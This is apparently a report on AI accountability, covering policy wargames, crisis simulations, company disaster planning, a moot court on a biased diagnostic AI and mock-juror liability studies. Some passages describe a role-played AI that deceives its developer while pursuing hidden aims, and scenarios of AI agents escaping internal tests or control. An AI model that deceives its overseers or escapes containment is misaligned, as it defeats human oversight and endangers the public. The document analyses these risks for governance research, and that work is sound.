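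The facilitators concluded that races to develop AI are destabilising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the result as support for a common fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The game's rules show how this pressure could discourage safety work. A company team has two actions, so if it uses one to commission an outside safety audit, it has only one left for everything else, while its rival may be using both to get ahead. The facilitators' recollections cannot show how much safety a typical company team sacrificed, or whether the threat of a penalty would have changed its choice.

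The designers also built the race into the game, so the games aren't evidence that real companies and states will race. The players' behavior during the race is more informative because their policy actions were open-ended.

The teams repeatedly reached international agreements, but the robustness of those agreements was a recurring problem. When a state promises to limit AI development, the other parties need a way to find out whether it has kept the promise and a means of responding if it has not. In the game, each team has to decide whether to honour its promise before it sees what the others have done. Real governments would have the same difficulty with research inside private laboratories.

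The facilitators also report that corporate and national interests were hard to align. This matters for oversight because a government may want to slow a company down for safety while depending on it to stay ahead of a rival state. The ministers in RAND's FlowGPT exercise faced a similar conflict after funding a developer. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the company and can argue back, bargain with the other state or refuse, which isn't possible when the company exists only in a briefing.

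Cyber security also mattered a great deal in the games. The paper's summary does not connect this with accountability, but if a rival state stole a company's model, the company could blame that state for any resulting harm.

The paper does not cover liability. None of its three research questions concerns who should pay for harm, and its list of recurring themes does not include compensation or court cases. None of the four teams in the game represents a court, an insurer or an injured person. A state team could spend a policy action on a liability law, but no one in the game would have a reason to sue under it.

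A modified game could fill part of this gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a type of policy game in which designers vary the conditions to learn how those conditions influence decisions. Facilitators could have some groups play the race under a law that makes developers pay for any harm their models cause, have others play it without that law, and compare how much the company teams spend on safety. They would need many runs, because groups also differ for many other reasons.

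### Later games give the AI a player

Teams in the structured version of Intelligence Rising research and use AI, while some later games treat it as a participant. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-hand account of an afternoon spent playing a rogue AI. About a dozen people sat round a conference table, in roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and the whole AI safety community, which one person represented. The game was set in the world of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

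In some runs of this exercise, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a set that includes both harmless and dangerous ones, so the other players cannot assume it is hostile or safe. Organisers also vary how competent governments are. In one version, an unusually competent US government led an international pause on AI development, and in another, China's government was the unusually competent one.

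Having a person play the AI makes it much easier to rehearse one accountability problem, in which the AI reassures the company that built it while pursuing some other aim. Afterwards, the group can review what the company's players knew, which warnings they dismissed and whether they told the government, as a court or an inquiry would after a real failure. The drawback is that the person has to guess how such a system would behave, and a good actor may make it more cunning, or more human, than a real one would be.

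*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes an exercise in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference, followed by a hint that China might have achieved AGI. The players represented US government departments and agencies, among others in the national security world, and had to coordinate on incomplete information. The exercise tests how a government decides, within hours, whether to believe what a company tells it, whereas Intelligence Rising follows a competition over years.

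### Companies prepare for the day after

In these games the companies are imaginary, and the players can only guess what a real chief executive would do. On 9 October 2026, the news site Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately making their own plans for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event.

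They expected the event would most likely be a cyberattack large enough to cut people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but the article gives no method for this forecast.

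OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. Its spokesperson added that the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning Curi describes includes searching for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress as quickly as possible. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They assumed Democrats would gain strength in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles, including lawmakers who did not understand the technology, an economy that depended heavily on building AI infrastructure, and open-weight models that nobody could recall.

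OpenAI's exercises and this political planning may be separate activities. Practising how to cut off a misused model requires engineers, security staff and someone who can phone the customers, while deciding what to tell a senator requires a different group. OpenAI's statement gives no details of which teams take part, what they practise or what they have found, so it does not show that any company has rehearsed cutting off a misused model well.

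Curi gives a real case that shows how hard it could be to assign blame. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacker from China had allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data. Models from at least two developers played a part in the crime, and each developer could blame the other's model. The customers would also have a complaint against their banks.

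In Bovens's terms, Congress is a forum these companies would have to answer to, and they are preparing Congress as well as their own answers. There is a reasonable case for this, since lawmakers who first learn how AI agents work in the week after a blackout will probably write worse laws, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. But the companies also have a stake in what Congress concludes. One proposal, a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI, has support in both parties and from some of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. A developer that had tried to shut down its own models in an exercise would know how long it took and which customers lost a service they relied on. Congress would need those results to judge the proposal, but the developer could choose whether to share them.

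### The case for rehearsing in private

Participants can be more honest when an exercise is private. An engineer is more likely to admit that she does not know who can suspend a large customer's account if her answer will not be made public. Some findings, such as that nobody watches a particular alarm at night, would also help attackers if published. A company can often act on what it learns without asking anyone else, because its chief executive can give the orders, as the defence secretary could after Eligible Receiver.

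The evidence that private rehearsal improves a company's response is thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite perhaps the best-known example, the oil company Shell, which used scenario planning and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. They also consider wargames well suited to planning for cyber incidents. But they found relatively little academic research on how organisations use wargames, and much of what practitioners have written appeared in the consulting firm McKinsey's own journal. Academics rarely have access to the large companies that run such games. Shell's success was also relative to its rivals, and a company can outperform its rivals without becoming more accountable to the people its products harm.

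The objection to private rehearsals is that the company that would have to answer for a failure also holds the evidence that it saw the failure coming. Suppose an exercise shows that no one on duty at weekends has the authority to stop a training run. If the company fixes this, everyone is safer and the secrecy has done little harm. If it delays and an AI agent escapes during a weekend, the record of the exercise becomes damaging evidence that the company knew about the gap. Executives who foresee this may keep the write-up vague, send it through their lawyers in the hope of keeping it out of court, or choose a milder scenario next time.

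Governments have also withheld exercise reports, but outsiders eventually learned the findings of Crimson Contagion and Cygnus, partly through a freedom of information request and a public inquiry. In the United States, freedom of information law covers government agencies but not private companies' files. An injured person could demand the records in a lawsuit, but only after the harm, and only if they knew enough to ask for them.

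### What a company could publish

OpenAI does not appear to have published any findings from its preparedness exercises, but it has published a good deal about real failures. In September 2026 it released six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. It also released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such cases and what each report will include. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to raise safety issues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company isolates models during research, monitors them in use, and responds to and discloses incidents.

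The reporting framework is voluntary, but it weakens the argument that a company cannot publish anything embarrassing about safety. A developer that can describe its model's misbehavior can also publish an account of how its staff got stuck in an exercise.

A useful summary could fit on two pages. It would give the date, the general type of event and the plan tested. It would list participants by role, so that readers could see whether they included anyone from the board, a customer or a government. It would describe each gap, name the post responsible for closing it and set a deadline. An entry might read: "Staff took 50 minutes to find someone with authority to suspend a customer's access at night. The head of operations will have a duty rota in place by 1 June." This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, but, like the action plans that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, it would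 let a journalist or legislator ask after the deadline whether the work had been done.

In its next summary, the company should report whether it met those deadlines. It should also explain what kinds of findings it has withheld and why, since readers could otherwise mistake a short list of gaps for a good result. An outside observer who attended the exercise could confirm that the summary was fair without revealing the details.

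Developers could also include exercise findings in the documents they write to justify continued training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. A developer that says it can halt a run quickly could support the claim by reporting how long its staff took to do so in an unannounced drill. The result would then be considered before the next run began, provided that someone outside the team that wanted to continue had to read it.

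Companies would still fear lawsuits, because a published gap that a company failed to fix by its deadline is good evidence of negligence. Legislators could reduce this fear by barring claimants from using the summary in court while letting them prove the same facts from other records. Injured people would lose a convenient document, but the company might never have written it without that protection.

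## A moot court on a biased cancer-detection system

The University of Vienna held a moot court on 22 May 2024 at CPDP, a conference in Brussels on computers, privacy and data protection. Eighteen fictional patients sued the maker of an AI system over wrong diagnoses of prostate cancer. They won because the company had not disclosed a limitation of its system. Nobody in RAND's exercises or Intelligence Rising played an injured person making a claim.

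### Eighteen patients and one defendant

*AI Liability in Health* (Saillant, Henne and Maisnier-Boché, 2024) describes the case and reproduces the judgment. A company called AI4MIND has developed a model that reads MRI scans, helps radiologists detect prostate cancer and suggests treatment. Eighteen patients discover that they were treated for a cancer they did not have. They sue the company and the clinic, but the organisers sent the claim against the clinic to a separate trial that was not part of the workshop.

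Conference attendees argued the case in two groups, one for the patients and one for the company. Another attendee assisted the judge, Lorraine Maisnier-Boché. The organisers gave the players a detailed description of the company's dataset, an account of its data governance and transparency measures, and the main provisions of the EU's planned new Product Liability Directive. The programme entry, CPDP's *Moot Court AI Liability in Health* (2024), specified that there was no evidence of malpractice by the doctors. It also specified that players were to assume that the AI Act, the new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive were all in force, although none of them was at the time.

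All the patients were of Middle Eastern origin. They suspected that AI4MIND had not tested its model enough for bias and argued that it had not been open about how well the model worked for people of different ethnic origins. The wrong diagnoses had caused them psychological distress that needed medical treatment.

AI4MIND replied that it had tested and validated the model rigorously. It argued that no medical tool is free of risk, and that bad outcomes could come from unforeseeable factors or a professional's mistake. It also stressed that the model only assisted medical staff, who made the final decision.

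Part of this defence was weaker than it sounds, because product liability does not depend on fault. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. AI4MIND could therefore be liable even if it had tested its model conscientiously.

### Damage, defect and causation

The judge had little trouble with damage. The patients had undergone unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment, suffered severe depression and paid for the treatment.

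AI4MIND had not trained or tested its model on an ethnically diverse population, and had not said so in the product documentation. The parties argued over whether this made the product defective. The judge ruled on the training and the documentation separately and reached opposite conclusions.

On training, she accepted that a clinic's need to diagnose patients of varied ethnic backgrounds could count as a foreseeable use. But she said, citing "established case law regarding computer programs" without naming a case, that a developer must meet special needs only if the customer has expressed them or asked for a customised version. The clinic had apparently done neither, so the failure to train the system on a wider population was not in itself a breach.

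She found for the patients on documentation. The model was probably a class IIa medical device, a medium-risk category, and EU rules require makers of such devices to supply adequate instructions. The model would also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, which adds duties on transparency and human oversight. Leaving out the limitation could breach both sets of rules, and a breach of safety rules allows a court to presume the product defective.

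She based her argument for causation partly on an analogy with the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if it plays a determining role in its users' decisions. She reasoned that the model's output could likewise count as an autonomous decision, regardless of the clinic's own liability. She also relied on a presumption of causation for technically complex cases.

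The judge wrote that the missing information "could qualify" as a breach and that the presumption "could apply", but found the company liable without explaining what resolved the uncertainty.

Her answer on training is also hard to reconcile with the law as adopted. Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, this means the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. What a customer ordered is a question for a contract dispute, and the patients had no contract with AI4MIND and could not have asked for a customised model. If their protection depended on the clinic's order, the developer could wait for the clinic to ask, the clinic could assume that the developer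 had already tested for everyone, and no one would be responsible for the task.

AI4MIND would still have had arguments under the correct legal test. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, and the public may not expect a diagnostic tool to be equally accurate for every group. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. That defence is weak here because testing the model on scans from a wider range of patients would probably have revealed the problem.

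### What the patients had to show

Under Article 10, a claimant still bears the burden of proof, but a court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant has shown certain other facts. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What the patients must show | What the court then presumes | Use in the Vienna case |
|---|---|---|
| AI4MIND failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to hand over | The product is defective | Not tested, because the organisers supplied the company's documents |
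| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective | The judge's route to a defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product is defective | Unlikely to help, because a misread scan can look like any other result |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Possibly available, but the judge did not cite it |
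| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The judge's second ground for causation |

The last presumption matters most for AI. In its recitals, the European Union gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that this is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove it or describe which features of the system cause the difficulty. If the difficulty concerns causation, the claimant only has to show that the defect is a likely cause of the damage.

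The judge quoted this provision without explaining how the patients had met either condition. Eighteen wrong diagnoses among people of similar origin are suspicious, but they alone do not show that the model performed worse for that group. The clinic might serve a mostly Middle Eastern neighbourhood, or it might have misdiagnosed other patients at the same rate. The patients needed error rates for their group and for other patients, and the published account gives none. If those rates had shown no difference, AI4MIND could have used them to rebut the presumption.

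A real group of patients would first have to obtain those figures. Under Article 9, they must present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents, such as a breakdown of errors by patient group. The moot skipped this stage, so it could not show whether eighteen patients with only a suspicion would have obtained the figures.

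Courts had begun to ease this burden before the new directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Boston Scientific's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The court held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the device itself was faulty. The new directive's recitals contain a similar rule for products from the same production series. Clinics that run the same version of a model have the same possible defect, so a judgment won by patients of one clinic could help patients of another.

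### The moot's law and the law in December 2026

The players argued from a proposal for the directive, which was not yet final. The judge cited Article 7 for the definition of defectiveness, whereas EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows that the Commission's original proposal had it in Article 6. She was evidently using a later version, probably close to the one the European Parliament (2024) had approved on 12 March, ten weeks before the moot. The passages she quoted are almost the same in the final directive of 23 October 2024, so the change of text does not affect the verdict.

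EU member states must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A model that a clinic bought in 2024 would normally remain under the 1985 directive, which lacks the new presumptions. A later update that substantially changed the model could bring it under the new rules.

Patients will also depend on national laws that some countries have not passed. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed theirs, while five countries had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. In Austria, the home of the moot's organisers, the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The laws may also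 differ between countries. Finland and Sweden proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption for complex cases easier to use there.

The AI Act now supports the judgment much less than the organisers assumed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. A model already on the market by then is exempt, as are further copies of it, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A patient misdiagnosed in 2027 therefore could not rely on a breach of those duties and would have to show that the missing information broke the medical device rules.

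Those rules are under revision too. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make them the primary framework for AI medical devices, ahead of the AI Act (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The AI Liability Directive, which the programme also told players to treat as law, never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The judge did not rely on the directive, so its withdrawal does not affect the verdict against AI4MIND. Besides easing the burden of proof, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers, according to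 Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The patients might have needed that help in their claim against the clinic, whose liability depended on fault.

### The missing clinic

The two claims have different legal tests, which was a good reason to separate them. The manufacturer is liable without fault, while a claim against a doctor usually depends on whether the doctor met the professional standard of care. Maroudas (2024), in *Fault–Based Liability for Medical Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI-related malpractice under German and Greek law as a fault-based claim. Leaving the clinic out also gave conference visitors a question they could answer in an afternoon.

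The drawback was that nobody argued about how to divide the blame between the doctors and the manufacturer. AI4MIND's most important factual argument was that doctors made the final decision, but no one represented the doctors or could describe what they had done. The players did not learn whether the radiologists had studied the scans themselves, how often they disagreed with the model, or whether they had ordered a biopsy before starting treatment.

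Both of the judge's grounds for causation depend on those facts. The SCHUFA analogy works only if the radiologists at the clinic gave the model's output a determining role. The second difficulty is that if the defect she found was missing information, it caused harm only where that information would have changed what somebody did. A radiologist might have testified that she would have sent these patients for a second reading had the instructions disclosed the limitation, or she might equally have admitted that nobody at the clinic read the instructions. That testimony could have decided the case, but the moot had no witness who could give it.

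Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. If the patients prove a defect and a causal link, AI4MIND owes them full compensation even if the clinic shares the blame, and can then try to recover part of it from the clinic under national law. A contract cannot limit what the company owes the patients, but it may determine which business bears the cost. A clinic that had signed terms like those of the Canadian AI scribe vendors could therefore end up paying much of the compensation for the company's defect.

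Patients could lose both cases if the claims are tried separately. The first court might find that the doctors' misjudgement alone caused the harm, and the second that the doctors had reasonably trusted a properly approved device. Each finding could be sound on the evidence before that court. A moot that heard both claims together would require one judge to choose a single account of what happened in the clinic. It would need only a third group of players and a page of evidence about the radiologists.

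### Changing one fact at a time

The moot produced one verdict on one set of facts. Its organisers could learn more about gaps in the law by changing one fact at a time and asking who could still recover compensation from whom. The four variations below are analysis and were not part of the moot. They assume that AI4MIND first sold the model after 8 December 2026 in a country that has implemented the directive.

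Suppose first that the model correctly reports no cancer, but the radiologist overrides it and orders treatment. The claim against AI4MIND fails, even if the model is defective for other patients, because the defect did not cause this harm. The claim against the clinic can still succeed if the patient proves fault, and the ignored result is useful evidence of it. Now suppose the radiologist only partly overrides the model, which wrongly reports an aggressive cancer. The radiologist downgrades it to a mild one but still orders treatment, so both errors contribute to the harm. AI4MIND remains liable for all of it, and the clinic may be liable as well.

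If AI4MIND's instructions had plainly warned that it had not tested the model on patients of Middle Eastern origin, the company would probably have won on the judge's reasoning. She had rejected the complaint about training, and the warning would have removed the complaint about information. The patients could still sue under the adopted directive, because its recitals state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe and that foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse. But they would have to show that the model itself was less safe than the public could expect, without the presumption based on missing information. The claim against the clinic would be much stronger, since its doctors would have used the model on the patients the warning described.

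The most troubling consequence of the moot's judgment in this variation is that a developer could read it as advice to add a sentence to the manual and leave the model unchanged. The directive gives the developer a better reason to fix the model, but only if courts judge the system by what the public expects rather than by what the clinic ordered.

In the third variation the loss is purely financial. The clinic discovers the error after a week, before any treatment, but the patient has already turned down a well-paid job abroad. He has no claim against AI4MIND under the directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. He was frightened but did not become ill, and psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. In the original case the patients could recover the cost of treatment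 because it followed from an injury. This patient would need to claim under his contract with the clinic or under national fault law. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped him prove a fault claim.

Financial losses of this kind are becoming more likely as companies sell AI agents that spend money on a customer's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. It also notes that the directive would make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money.

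The same exclusion applies to discrimination. The eighteen patients complained that the model had served them worse because of their origin, but under the directive they could recover damages only because they had also become ill or undergone treatment. If the bias had only caused longer waits and repeated scans, they would have had to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Finally, suppose another company bought AI4MIND's model, retrained it on scans from a different hospital and sold the result to the clinic. The patients probably still have a claim, but the right defendant depends on how the defect arose. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a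 way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard.

If the retraining introduced the bias, the other company is liable, and AI4MIND can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the model. If the bias was there from the start, AI4MIND remains liable, and the other company can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. That defence suits a machine with a replaced motor better than a retrained model, because retraining may change a model's behaviour throughout. If neither company can prove its defence, the patients can recover the full amount from either. But if AI4MIND authorised the retraining, it cannot use the defence that the defect came later.

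Two versions of this last variation would change the list of defendants. In one, the clinic retrains the model itself. It might then count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop a product for their own use. It could then face a no-fault claim, and there would be less reason to try it separately. In the other, university researchers released the original model as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity. The directive does not apply to such software, so the patients could claim only against the company that built the model into a commercial product.

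### What has happened since

The Vienna team returned to healthcare at the same conference in 2025. In *CPDP.ai 2025*, Hartl, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a healthcare facility wants to introduce an AI tool for predicting, diagnosing and treating cancer. This time the case centred on the institution using the AI, but it concerned data protection, so the participants still did not argue the dispute between clinic and manufacturer.

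Politicians still disagree about the gap in financial and fault-based claims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability act. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. However, the AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems, and does not give the patient who lost the job abroad a right to compensation.

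## Mock jurors and mock accident investigators

The Vienna moot left out the doctors who had used AI4MIND's model. Researchers have tested how ordinary people judge such doctors by using mock jurors, research participants who give a verdict on a written or staged case. Roboticists have staged accidents to learn what evidence an investigator would need to work out what the people and the machine did.

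### A radiologist who missed what the AI had found

In June 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment on radiologists' liability in the journal NEJM AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered two fictional lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

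The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the facts. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so a correct warning from the AI hurt the defence much more than a shared error helped it.

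Participants became more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Among those told that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, some also learned the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of scans it marks as clear that contain an abnormality. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein said people who knew the AI was imperfect also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it. He suspects that people otherwise think of AI as magic.

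An error rate describes a product's performance over many scans, so it cannot show whether a radiologist looked carefully at a particular scan. But the defence has a strong reason to want the error rate because it affects the verdict, and the developer or the hospital is more likely than the radiologist to have it. A radiologist may need error rates for a defence, just as the patients in Vienna needed AI4MIND's error rates for their case against the company.

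### Doctors who took the AI's advice

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

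Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and added German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table gives the average ratings. Higher numbers mean participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

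| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but among US adults the difference shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The penalty for overruling an AI seems real, but its size may depend on the year and the sample.

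Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give an unusual dose and gave the standard one got no clear credit for it. In 2020 participants rated them slightly lower than doctors who had accepted the advice, and in the later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent. These results contradict a prediction by legal scholars that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unorthodox AI advice, because the law favours standard care.

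Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German doctors, like the US public, weigh both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence is weaker for the doctors because only 248 remained in the analysis and the interaction between the two factors was not statistically significant among them.

### The incentive for the human supervisor

These experiments suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid liability should usually agree with the AI, at least when it recommends standard care or warns of danger. Jurors are fairly forgiving when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, but harsh when the doctor overrules an AI that proves right. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a researcher's complaint about biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI".

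Hospitals keep a human in charge partly so that somebody will disagree when the AI is wrong. If the AI reports a brain bleed that isn't there, a radiologist who goes along with it may deny a stroke patient a blood-thinning drug that could have prevented lasting damage. The radiologists in Bernstein's study always missed something real, so his results do not show how jurors would treat a false alarm, but a radiologist worried about lawsuits might still prefer to go along with the AI.

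The incentive to follow the AI's advice does no harm where the AI is right more often than the doctor. It matters most when a doctor has good reason to doubt the advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident the advice will injure the patient should reject it despite the legal protection, partly because liability arises only if harm occurs.

Bernstein's team then tested whether changing the radiologist's workflow would reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI correctly flagged. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist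 had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of forming an independent opinion from the effect of looking twice. A second reading also takes time, and hospitals buy these systems largely to save time. A busy radiologist might rush the first reading just to have it on record, which would improve the legal defence without helping the patient.

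### When jurors blame the AI itself

Jurors may also want to blame the AI, which cannot pay compensation or be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US mock jurors two of four cases each: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the AI's deployer, the user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

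Three participants started with the same answer in the manuscript case, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares, which gave the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, the third participant's change would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

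In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share ended up with the victim or the user. This figure includes people who spread the AI's share in proportion. In 27% of answers, the victim or user received more blame than a proportional split would have given them. The 27% figure is better evidence of a real shift, but it may still be too high because the researchers did not ask a comparison group to answer twice with the AI still on the list. Some people might have changed their numbers anyway.

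Nguyen and colleagues relate this shift to the "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for the way the nearest human operator can take too much of the blame for an automated system's failure. They cite studies of self-driving cars with mixed findings on how people divide blame between human and machine. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations tested. In another cited study, Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

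Nguyen's experiment had no developer separate from the deployer, because the researchers expected two companies to divide the cost by contract. So it cannot show how jurors would treat a dispute like the one between the maker of an AI scribe's speech model and the company that built the scribe.

In the last round, some participants learned about a legal rule with a threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who bears at least 50% of the fault. A calculator showed how their percentages would affect the payout. Of these participants' 258 answers, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had learned only rules without a threshold. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Such cases were rare, but they show that a juror's stated reasons may leave out what changed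 the verdict.

### From a written case to a real jury

The participants in these experiments read short written cases and answered individually. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a real jury would normally hear one expert who favoured taking the AI's advice and another who did not. Real jurors also discuss the case, and a large majority may win over the rest. If three-quarters of individuals favour the patient, the proportion of juries that would do so could therefore be quite different.

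About a third of the people who completed Tobia's survey failed comprehension questions about the story. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, although including them did not change the findings. Lawyers at a real trial would have more time to explain the facts, but the facts would also be much more complicated.

No doctor lost money because of these verdicts, so mock jurors may be freer with blame, or more careful about the rules, than people deciding a real person's case. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in places where doing so would bar compensation. Other differences between places with and without that rule might explain the result, but it suggests that real jurors may adjust their findings more often than Nguyen's participants did.

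Mock verdicts can still be useful outside court, because most malpractice claims settle and lawyers negotiate partly by predicting what a jury would do. Tacconelli and colleagues add that expectations about liability can reach doctors through hospital policies and insurers.

The experiments also gave jurors facts that a party in a real case would have to prove. Bernstein's participants knew that the AI had flagged the scan. The double reading changed the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by more than 20 percentage points, but it would help a real radiologist only if a record showed that the first opinion came before the AI's result.

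### Three robot accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project led by Alan Winfield in Bristol and Marina Jirotka in Oxford, has studied what such a record should contain. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the project's main device as a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. The device continuously stores the robot's sensor readings and information about its internal state.

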